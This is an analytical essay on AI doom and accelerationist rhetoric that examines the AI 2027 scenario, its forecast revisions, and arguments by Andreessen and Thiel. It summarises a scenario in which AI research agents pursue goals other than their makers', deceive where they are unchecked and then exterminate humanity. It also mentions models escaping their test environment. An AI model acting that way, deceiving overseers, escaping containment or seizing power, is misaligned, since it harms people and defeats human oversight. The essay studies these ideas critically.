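Coxon's warning gave one rough deadline, the end of the decade, and no steps leading up to it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave dozens of dates, some only a few months after it went online on April 3, 2025. It is a story about how a company might build superintelligence by the end of 2027 and what might happen afterwards.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, who ranked first all-time in the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI researcher; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in livelier prose. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. In 2021, more than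 a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo had written a scenario that correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. His authority came partly from this record, so a failed prediction could do it serious damage.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever American lab is ahead. OpenBrain uses its AIs to do AI research, and the better AIs that result do the research faster. Early in 2026, its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI help. That multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. By then, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are doing the research, and their goals differ from OpenBrain's. Training rewarded them for succeeding at tasks, but it could reward honesty only where someone could check. China has meanwhile stolen an earlier model, so neither the company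 nor the White House wants to slow down.

The story splits in late 2027, when a small committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, they keep using it, superintelligence arrives in December, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. In the "slowdown" ending, they stop using it and build AI that people can control, and humanity survives. The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

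### A countdown in the present tense

No rhetorical scholar appears to have published a study of *AI 2027*, so this reading is new. The scenario gives the sequence of events that O'Leary's topos of time requires to readers, who move through it as the dates pass. In April 2025, the events of the first chapter were about to begin. A reader in December 2026 has reached the period covered by "AI Takes Some Jobs", and the next chapter is set in January 2027.

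When a predicted event happens roughly on schedule, the rest of the story feels more likely, sometimes more than the evidence justifies. *AI 2027* notes that its forecast through 2026 mostly extends existing trends and that what follows is much less certain. A correct guess that people in 2025 would find AI shopping assistants unreliable is weak evidence about whether Agent-4 would turn on its makers.

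The chapters also cover shorter periods as the story goes on. Five of them cover mid-2025 to the end of 2026, and after that there is one a month. Foust and Murphy counted compressed time as a mark of the tragic frame, but here it also reflects the forecast that research will speed up. The present tense is another tragic marker, as are remedies that repeatedly come too late. OpenBrain tightens its security too late to stop the theft, and rival companies ask for regulation too late to get it.

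AI 2027's treatment of evil is mostly comic in Burke's sense. OpenBrain's staff are rushed and overconfident, and they put the burden of proof on "any naysayers". The safety team fixes the AI's bad behavior without knowing whether it has fixed the cause. Chinese leaders reason much as American ones do. The scenario uses an invented company to avoid singling out a real one, so readers have no specific culprit to punish.

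The two endings of *AI 2027* leave the future open, but only from the committee's decision onward. Everything before it is the same in both, including the arms race, the theft and the disobedient AI. For Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, people are free to choose until someone builds a superintelligence and are doomed afterwards. The decision in *AI 2027* also belongs to a handful of people in a closed room, so a reader who accepts the story can do little except hope that they choose well. *AI 2027* did give readers one task, which was to write competing scenarios, and offered prizes for the best.

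### What the year in the title meant

AI 2027 presents 2027 as the most likely single year for superintelligence to arrive, which statisticians call the mode, but does not predict that it will arrive then. The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50 percent, and it can fall much later. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 18 percent in 2027, 14 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the other 48 percent thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, the median is late 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is an 82 percent chance the milestone won't arrive in 2027.

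Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when he began writing and 2028 when he published. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander told readers to think of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than most of the team expected. But the scenario's introduction called it the authors' "best guess", and they added a note about the mode only in November 2025, so it is partly understandable that some readers took the title as a prediction.

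Lifland later defended the detail in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific story is valuable even if that story is unlikely. He is right that detail makes a forecast easier to check. But detail also makes a story more vivid, and people tend to find vivid stories more probable, even though each added detail makes them less probable.

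### The date moves out and back

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists its authors' median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. The table shows forecasts from the scenario's publication onward. From April 2026 the group's updates focused on milestones before AGI, so the later rows are not directly comparable with the first four. An "automated coder" is AI so good that the leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" meets the same standard for the whole research staff.

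| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (previously late 2029) | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
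| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The dates first moved later because the group corrected mistakes in its model and then replaced it. The new model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) on December 31, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. By April the dates were moving earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

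The largest revision came on November 10, 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that happening by November. The model had underestimated how much AI helps before it can do the whole job, an estimate they had lowered in December.

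The AI 2027 team now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Simple extrapolations of several trends put the researcher's arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028. In 2025 the team had written that their scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". In November 2026 they called for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement.

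### Early, on time and late

The scenario's most dramatic milestones are still ahead, including OpenBrain's superhuman coder in March 2027 and its superhuman AI researcher that August. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the forecasts whose dates had passed with events, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extended the comparison to mid-2026. The last row of the table comes from the November update.

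| In the scenario | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants that order food but struggle to win users, mid-2025 | ChatGPT agent appeared in July 2025 and struggled to win users | On time |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% | Late |
| $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company, 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Slightly early |
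| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI had one by October | Late |
| Coding automation, early 2026 | Coding agents became far more useful and popular | On time |
| China merges its AI projects and makes them a priority, mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 | Missed |
| AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, spring 2027 | Anthropic was at about this level in autumn 2026 | About five months early |

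In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the overall pace at about 65 percent of the scenario's, and by August the estimate was 70 to 90 percent. These figures depend on the method. In February, averaging by category gave at most 66 percent, while averaging individual predictions gave 75 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own predictions, although they published the spreadsheet. Their biggest error as of August was predicting that AI would become a much more prominent public issue. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no change.

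Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. The AI Futures Project pushed its dates back in 2025, but these results show that AI forecasts do not always overestimate progress.

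### Revised forecasts and rescued prophecies

A forecast date can move later without anyone having made a mistake. If a breakthrough has a 20 percent chance each year, the median is always about three years away. A forecaster who says 2028 in 2025 will say 2029 in 2026 if nothing has happened, without having changed their mind. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved by nearly two and a half years in the nine months to January 2026, which is more than the passage of time explains, so he had changed his mind.

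O'Leary's history of failed dates includes both honest corrections and evasions. The Millerites corrected a real error when they moved their predicted date to 1844. The AI Futures Project also corrected errors, including a badly drawn curve on the AI 2027 website. So finding a mistake in a failed calculation doesn't make someone a forecaster. The Millerites stayed just as confident in their method after it failed, and their final correction placed the event in heaven, where nobody could check whether it had happened.

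A fair test is whether the forecaster published, before the evidence came in, what evidence would change the forecast and in which direction, and then changed it accordingly. Probability theory supplies a related check. A forecaster's current probability that something will happen by a fixed date should equal the average value they expect that probability to have after they see more evidence. Anyone who knows that next month's evidence will raise their estimate should raise it today. Revisions that always go the same way suggest that a forecaster is ignoring something.

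The AI Futures Project does fairly well on this test. Its dates have moved in both directions, and in its November update it admitted that the model was wrong and listed possible reasons. The scenario gave outsiders something to compare with events. In August 2026 Kokotajlo also wrote down his rule for using it, which is to estimate how fast reality is moving relative to the scenario and then stretch or shrink the rest of the timeline to match. If reality moves at 75 percent of the scenario's speed, this gives an automated coder in mid-2027. He stated the rule more than a year after publishing the scenario, but in time for anyone to apply it in 2027.

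The group weakens its case by repeatedly changing its main measure. It relied first on the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete, then gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, and then relied on METR's report. Each change had a reason, but each also gave the group room to reach the result it already expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the group might have been "subconsciously biased" when choosing the model's settings. Only that update made clear that the forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. The condition is reasonable, since a driver who brakes doesn't refute a prediction that the car would otherwise have crashed. But the group should say in advance how much slowing would count, because otherwise any small delay could later excuse a failed forecast.

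The nearest equivalent to the Millerites' heaven, where a predicted event could happen unseen, would be a company's private servers. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps its strongest models secret, and the definition of a superhuman AI researcher depends on whom a company would rather fire. If 2027 ends with no visible change, a believer could say that the milestone had been reached in secret. Outsiders already have trouble checking such claims. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that something was missing, so the public has an independent assessment but lacks much of the evidence behind it.

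Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 is a good example of stating a condition beforehand. It defines "dramatic acceleration" as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met this condition, days after the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently" do so. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Because the condition was stated beforehand, she and Anthropic can disagree about the measurement, but neither can change the definition.

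People can also rescue a prophecy by keeping the predicted catastrophe and changing its cause. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* argues that this has happened repeatedly since 1945. The main fear about nuclear war shifted from blast to fallout to nuclear winter, and the main fear about industry shifted from pollution to warming. These examples fit the pattern less well than the essay suggests, because the successive predictions often came from different people and each had its own evidence. The AI Futures Project has kept the same cause, AI that automates AI research, through all its revisions.

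### What critics and supporters made of the changes

In January 2026, news outlets reported the later dates as a postponed doomsday. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the "new horizon" for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the authors as "backpedaling". The AI Futures Project replied that several such stories had compared its old mode (the single most likely year) with the output of a new model that used Lifland's settings, and had presented the difference as a change in Kokotajlo's views. It conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

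The correction did not spread widely. In October 2026, after two updates had brought the dates closer, Voss (2026) still reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2034, though both figures were wrong. A year earlier, El Louadi had wrongly written that *AI 2027* predicted near-certain ruin, although one of its two endings is hopeful.

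A month after Voss's article, Defense One presented an admission of error as a reason to pay attention. The headline of its story, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), continued with the claim that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), a sympathetic newsletter writer, agreed with the direction of the November update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting. He also wrote that past predictive failures "are not what is important". He may be right when it comes to deciding how much to prepare, but readers who can't judge the evidence themselves have little besides the forecasters' record to go on.

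Kokotajlo kept his access to officials after the January stories. He testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. Whether ordinary readers trust him less is unknown, since there appears to be no polling on the question.

Careful revision may also make a warning less convincing. The day after the November update, Wennerberg (2026) wrote in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that "prophets of doom have updated their timelines". He accepted that they were sincere and declined to judge whether they were right, but their calm puzzled him. He wrote that if he expected the apocalypse soon, he "wouldn't be making pretty charts about it", and he found protesters who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates easier to believe. Forecasters need the charts to show what would change their forecasts, but to a reader like Wennerberg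 the charts suggest that nobody is really afraid.

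## Accelerationists and their own catastrophe warnings

Accelerationists, who want AI built faster, also warn of disaster, but they say it would come from slowing down. Industries facing regulation argued this way long before chatbots existed, and a study of the American coal industry explains how the argument works.

### The coal industry's apocalypse

In *Industrial Apocalyptic*, Peeples, Bsumek and colleagues (2014) defined industrial apocalyptic as stories about the imminent end of an industry or economic system, told to influence public opinion and policy. They objected that most people associate apocalyptic rhetoric with environmentalists, which makes industry look like the sensible center and hides the catastrophes that industry itself predicts. They complained that even Foust and Murphy had taken nearly all their examples from the environmental side.

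Their material included coal advertisements from 1921 to 2012, the videos and print ads of two industry-backed campaigns, and books and opinion pieces by sympathetic commentators. The narrator of one television ad warned that federal environmental rules would put tens of thousands of Americans out of work and could triple electricity rates. A print ad imitated the welcome sign at the West Virginia border, with the words "A federal no-job zone" across it.

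Kansas's environment secretary refused the air-quality permits a coal-fired power plant needed to expand, citing the risks of carbon dioxide. The group Kansans for Affordable Energy responded with photographs of Vladimir Putin, Hugo Chávez and Mahmoud Ahmadinejad and the question "Why are These Men Smiling?" The group's answer was that Kansas would now import more natural gas from countries like theirs, and it did not discuss the risks of carbon dioxide.

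These texts repeatedly claim that a disaster is near and that people in government or the environmental movement have caused it. They treat the audience as blameless and describe the culprits as inept, devious or malicious, and impossible to reform.

Edward Appel, a Burke scholar whom Peeples and colleagues cite, places burlesque halfway between comedy and tragedy. The audience laughs the fool out of public life, rather than correcting him as in comedy or destroying him as in tragedy. People can still prevent the disaster by getting rid of a person or institution, for example by voting out a president or abolishing an agency.

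The coal industry was a political insider. It gave $13.4 million to federal campaigns in the 2012 election cycle and had been spending an average of $18 million on lobbying since 2010. Its advertising, however, portrayed coal as a persecuted underdog and "unelected bureaucrats" as the ones in power. Casting regulators as tyrants lets a company that resists regulation pose as a rebel. In a 2012 video that two coal groups posted, a narrator lists ways to ruin the country, such as making cheap energy expensive, and finishes, "If I wanted America to fail, I suppose I wouldn't change a thing." The industry wanted the government to leave coal alone, though the video sounds like a call to revolution.

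Peeples and colleagues think such warnings provoke less backlash than environmental ones because they require less of people. An environmentalist may tell people that their cars and lawns are part of the problem, whereas the coal ads ask them to call a legislator and blame someone else. This is plausible, but the study did not measure the backlash or the ads' effects. Coal really was in trouble, with its share of American electricity down from about half to below 40 percent by spring 2012. Cheap natural gas was a major reason, but that did not fit a campaign that blamed the government.

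### Andreessen and the deaths that delay would cause

Marc Andreessen helped create one of the first popular web browsers and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. According to TIME, the firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. In June 2023, the month after hundreds of experts signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, Andreessen published a long reply on the firm's website, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He followed it with a broader declaration in October.

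Andreessen (2023) gives his clearest vision of an end in the October text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He writes that societies, "like sharks, grow or die". Without growth, they fall into stagnation and infighting, then "degradation, collapse, and ultimately death". He argues that only technology can keep growth going, because population and natural resources have limits. He believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

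The coal literature contains a similar accusation. The radio host Mark Levin claimed that Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* warned about pesticides, had conspired with regulators and environmental groups to distort the science on DDT, "leading to genocide-like numbers of deaths" in poor countries. Levin and Andreessen both treat opponents of a technology as the killers of people it might have saved.

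Andreessen sets no date for the collapse, although every day matters if any delay causes deaths. His remedy is to build. According to The Decoder's summary of his June essay, he argues that large companies and start-ups should develop AI aggressively, open-source AI should spread without barriers, and governments should not shelter the biggest companies from competition.

He is less consistent about the villain. "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas", he writes, and he invites people "captured" by those ideas to change their minds. This is comic in Burke's sense. Yet his talk of murder suggests a murderer, and he attributes to the elites a "nihilistic wish" for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death".

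A Fortune columnist (2023) accused him of attacking straw men and asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. Yudkowsky in effect did, because the halt he wanted on large training runs would have kept medical researchers from using whatever those runs produced.

Delaying AI can lead to deaths it would have prevented, and to that extent Andreessen's argument is an ordinary forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better AI would prevent 100 deaths a day. A six-month pause would then lead to about 18,000 deaths, which anyone who wants a pause should take into account. But if the pause also lowered the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 lives on average. Andreessen's conclusion therefore holds only if the chance of extinction is practically zero or a pause would do nothing to reduce it.

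Andreessen argues in his a16z essay that the chance of AI deciding to kill people is practically zero, and calls the idea "a profound category error". He says AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it won't come to life "any more than your toaster will". This doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument doesn't require AI to be alive. Stockfish isn't alive, but it reliably beats human chess players, and the OpenAI models that got out of their test environment in 2026 weren't alive either.

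The forecast can't support the accusation of murder. By the same reasoning, a regulator who insists on testing a new heart drug would be murdering every patient who dies during the trial if the drug turns out to work.

### "Doomer" and "cult"

In his June essay, Andreessen divides the people who want AI regulated into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". Economists took the names from Prohibition, when Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. Andreessen puts many safety researchers among the bootleggers, because they "are paid to be doomers". In discussing the sincere ones, he notes that California produced Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family, and then says that AI risk "has developed into a cult".

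The essay's exaggeration is burlesque. Andreessen quotes a definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming total transformation of society, and inserts AI into it in brackets. Where the definition mentions dramatic events that believers think can change the world, he inserts "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI". Yudkowsky had accepted a risk of nuclear war but had not proposed nuclear strikes, so Andreessen turns a "perhaps" into a "positively", as Burke said burlesque writers do.

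Andreessen finds the cult's members "engaging at dinner parties and on TV". He doesn't want anyone to punish them and asks only that their beliefs "not determine the future of laws and society". Appel considered this kind of exclusion from public life typical of burlesque.

The essay cites the group's extreme views, wealthy donors and resemblance to the definition as evidence that it is a cult. The definition is a poor test because Andreessen inserts "AI utopia, dystopia, and/or end of the world" where it says that all things will be changed, and that would fit almost anyone with strong opinions about AI. The people warning of catastrophe also disagree more than one would expect of a cult. Hubinger works at Anthropic, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop companies like Anthropic from training larger models.

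The religious comparison applies at least as well to the manifesto. Andreessen says he is "here to bring the good news", which is what the word "gospel" means, and ends with a list of "Patron Saints". One admirer who shared the text asked whether the ideology was moving "toward religion status". The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, treats the two sides alike by comparing their quarrel to a religious schism.

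"Doomer" covers more people than "cult". Andreessen uses it for people who expect AI to kill everyone, people who worry about misinformation, and people who expect machines to take jobs. An economist who forecasts unemployment gets the same name as Yudkowsky, so a reader who finds one of them ridiculous has a reason to ignore the other. Accelerationists also call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. 404 Media describes their language as that of a high-stakes battle between good accelerationists and evil decelerationists.

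By 2026, "doomer" had also become an ordinary description. Thelot's essay for the Social Science Research Council contrasts "the doomers" with "the AI optimists", apparently without mockery. The word still suggests a gloomy temperament, while "optimist" is a compliment in most of America. Bender and Hanna, who dislike both camps, use "Doomer" as an insult.

Andreessen also poses as an outsider, as the coal industry does. He writes that young engineers are working "against a wall of fear-mongering and doomerism" that portrays them as villains. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him and that he was to be a star guest at Schumer's next forum on AI. Someone about to advise the Senate leader is not shut out of the argument, though he can still have real opponents, and the heads of the major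 AI companies had just signed a warning about extinction.

### Thiel's Antichrist

In September 2025, Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rises to power shortly before the end of the world. Recordings leaked, and Gizmodo reported that in the first lecture Thiel said the Antichrist of earlier centuries would have been an evil scientist, but today's is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He added, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, whom Thiel had once funded.

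Thiel argues that activists frighten people with talk of catastrophe, and that frightened people accept a world government that promises "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In his account, the Antichrist then takes over that government. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), Thiel called Thunberg, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because they "argue for world government to stop science". He thought parts of the system already existed in tax treaties, financial surveillance and economic sanctions.

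Thiel's time limit is this century, and within it he sets a stranger one, the lifetime of the Antichrist. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* quotes him as saying that one man must conquer the world and "only has one lifetime to do that". The Antichrist would therefore have to be young and quick, and Thiel dwelt on 33, about the age at which both Christ and Alexander the Great died. The newsletter calls this "florid poppycock", so Thiel's critics also use burlesque.

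Thiel declined to offer a "systematic formula" as a remedy and told his listeners that they had choices to make. He said the United States might be the seat of the Antichrist or the katechon, a biblical term for whatever holds the Antichrist back. By O'Leary's standards, the lectures present evil as tragic but the future as at least partly open.

Thiel's warnings draw their authority from scripture and, for some of his audience, from his money. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, his friend and fellow investor Joe Lonsdale concedes that the subject sounds wacky but tells readers to "consider the source", a man who made the first investment in Facebook and was the first in Silicon Valley to write Donald Trump a check. Good bets on companies and candidates are some evidence of judgment, but much weaker evidence that he reads the Book of Revelation correctly.

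Thiel's phrase "stop all science" is a caricature, since the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares drafted would leave most of science alone. In other respects, he is fairer to his opponents than a burlesque writer would be. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel's "legionnaires" are naive people who serve the Antichrist without knowing it. First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic* says that Thiel sees the choice between "Antichrist or Armageddon" as the central political dilemma of the age. He therefore regards both the disaster and the proposed protection from it as real dangers, whereas Andreessen denies that the disaster is possible.

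Even without the theology, Thiel's argument raises a serious objection to a worldwide halt, because a tyrant could inherit the power to enforce it. Konstantinou had a similar worry about surveillance. People who share these worries can bargain over the number of inspectors, what they may look at and when their powers expire. Agreeing on such limits is harder for someone who believes the inspectors are preparing the way for the Antichrist.

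Lichtenberg goes further and says that under the theory, people can't discuss any form of AI regulation in good faith. This is a little too strong, since one can reason with people who are merely naive. He also complains that Thiel's description of the Antichrist exactly fits the people who want to regulate Thiel. He cites reports that by July 2026 Thiel had extended the argument to Pope Leo XIV, who is open to regulating AI.

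That overlap makes the lectures resemble industrial apocalyptic, but only partly. Coal companies advertised to voters, whereas Thiel first spoke in private and later published essays on the subject. Coal ads also would not have included an admission like his that the system he fears had "partially co-opted" companies like PayPal and Palantir. The historian Matthew Avery Sutton, whom The Week's *Religion* quotes, writes that the Antichrist "has long haunted American politics", so Thiel did not need to invent a villain to suit his investments. Yudkowsky replied dryly that authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's views compatible with conventional Christian belief.

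### Losing the future to China

The a16z essay ends with its own warning of catastrophe. After rejecting four fears about AI and accepting a fifth, that criminals and hostile governments will misuse it, Andreessen writes that the "single greatest risk" is that China "wins global AI dominance". He says the Chinese Communist Party wants AI to control its population and will spread that system wherever it builds phone networks, lends money or offers apps. In his account, the Party is the villain and Western panic about AI helps it. He describes a race with China but gives no date for the catastrophe. His remedy is to "lean into AI as hard as we possibly can", which he likens to Ronald Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union.

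His firm was still making a version of this argument three years later, in April 2026. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a page introducing a talk by Andreessen's co-founder, blamed the Biden administration for keeping American models closed while Chinese developers gave theirs away. It described the result as "handing cultural dominance to Beijing's weights". Weights are the numbers inside a trained model, and the fear is that Chinese values built into them will shape how billions of devices describe the Tiananmen Square massacre. The page's proposed remedy is for Americans to release open models of their own.

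The Kansas coal ad has the same structure, in which an official at home makes a cautious decision and a foreign enemy smiles. In both cases the official's reason for caution gets little attention, because the important question has become whom the decision helps.

Much of the China argument is still an ordinary forecast about competition. If American companies must wait six months for approval and Chinese companies don't, the Chinese will probably gain ground. How much depends on the size of the American lead and how quickly ideas spread across borders, both of which people can estimate and debate. It also depends on whether China would keep going if America slowed down. Andreessen assumes that it would. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that binds both countries. If China would sign and keep one, this argument against slowing down would lose most of its force. Otherwise, Yudkowsky and Soares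 would have to admit that American restraint has a serious disadvantage.

The forecast becomes apocalyptic when "wins" means wins forever. Countries have often lost the lead in a technology and regained it, so predicting a permanent defeat requires a further argument, perhaps that very capable AI would let its owner stay ahead indefinitely. That claim fits awkwardly with Andreessen's essay, where he writes that AI is "like air" and will be everywhere, since anyone can learn to build it from free courses. If so, it is hard to see how one country could dominate it. And if AI could give one government permanent control of the world, it is much more dangerous than his comparison of it to a toaster suggests.

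### Forecasts and apocalypses

Accelerationists make both ordinary forecasts and apocalyptic arguments, sometimes in the same paragraph. The classification below is new and depends mainly on whether the harm they predict is a catastrophic end. Some entries are debatable.

| Claim | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation will protect big AI companies from competitors (a16z) | Forecast | Predicts a familiar cost, and people can check it |
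| Regulation, policy and infrastructure hold AI back more than technology does (a16z) | Forecast | Describes obstacles and foretells no end |
| Slowing AI will cost lives (Andreessen) | Forecast | Someone could estimate the number |
| Slowing AI is "a form of murder" (Andreessen) | Victimage | Turns a cost into a crime with a culprit |
| Without growth, societies collapse and die (Andreessen) | Apocalyptic | Total end, no date |
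| Stopping AI everywhere would leave no "society left to protect" (a16z) | Apocalyptic, with a condition | Total end, if governments try it |
| A slower America will lose ground to China | Forecast | Depends on leads and delays that people can estimate |
| China's vision displaces the Western way of life (a16z) | Leans apocalyptic | Treats losing a race as final |
| The Antichrist will rule through a world state this century (Reason) | Apocalyptic | Foretold end, horizon and supernatural villain |

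The first claim deserves attention despite the mockery around it. Andreessen's example is the law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger, he says, and large AI companies could likewise welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Some left-wing critics of the people warning about AI catastrophe share this suspicion.

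Andreessen would reject the word "apocalyptic" for his own work. He writes that he believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse", and he quotes the physicist David Deutsch's statement that "the future is open, not predetermined". He answers the charge of self-interest by citing the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it produces. That is a good reason to think innovation benefits the public, though 2 percent of a very large sum can still influence an investor's opinions. Instead of a ban, he proposes that governments enforce existing laws against hacking and terrorism and use AI to defend against both.

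Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, are more skeptical of Andreessen's claim that the future is open. They compared his manifesto with texts by MIRI and by the DAIR institute, which studies the harms AI already causes, and concluded that each group presents the path of technology as already determined. This is only partly true of Andreessen. He describes markets and technology as a machine that "spirals continuously upward" forever, but he wouldn't need to write manifestos if nobody could stop it. His argument resembles the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with the condition reversed. People can choose whether to interfere, but once they have chosen, the outcome is certain.

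Marc Andreessen's best defense is to ask those who warn of AI catastrophe, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" They now have some answers that they lacked in 2023, including published thresholds for how fast AI is speeding up its own development. Part of his own case can also be falsified, because researchers could compare how soon patients get useful AI treatments under strict and loose rules. But his prediction that a society without growth will die has no date or threshold, so if a country stagnated for fifty years, he could still say that its end was coming.

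## Attempts to warn without foretelling doom

Yudkowsky and Andreessen each describe a choice in which one option leads to certain disaster. Others have tried to discuss the dangers of AI while leaving the outcome open, roughly as O'Leary advised when he recommended the comic frame. Three attempts attracted attention in 2025 and 2026: an essay by two academics, an essay by the head of an AI company, and a documentary by a frightened father-to-be. Rhetorical scholars have apparently not classified any of them, so these readings are new and other critics might dispute them.

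### An ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect the change to take decades because people have to invent methods and build products with them, and then millions of others have to change how they work. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

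In this future people stay in control of AI, and the worst harm comes from people and organizations using it for their own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more inequality, surveillance and concentrated power, and they blame "the current path of capitalism" rather than any particular villain. Institutions can learn. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a stock-market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too fast. This view is close to Burke's comic frame, which treats people as mistaken rather than evil. But greed isn't always a mistake, since a company that uses AI to exploit its workers may be getting the result it intended.

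The essay mostly addresses policymakers. It recommends that they invest in resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it, through early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and better defenses against hackers. It also recommends that they reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that restrict powerful AI to a few approved developers.

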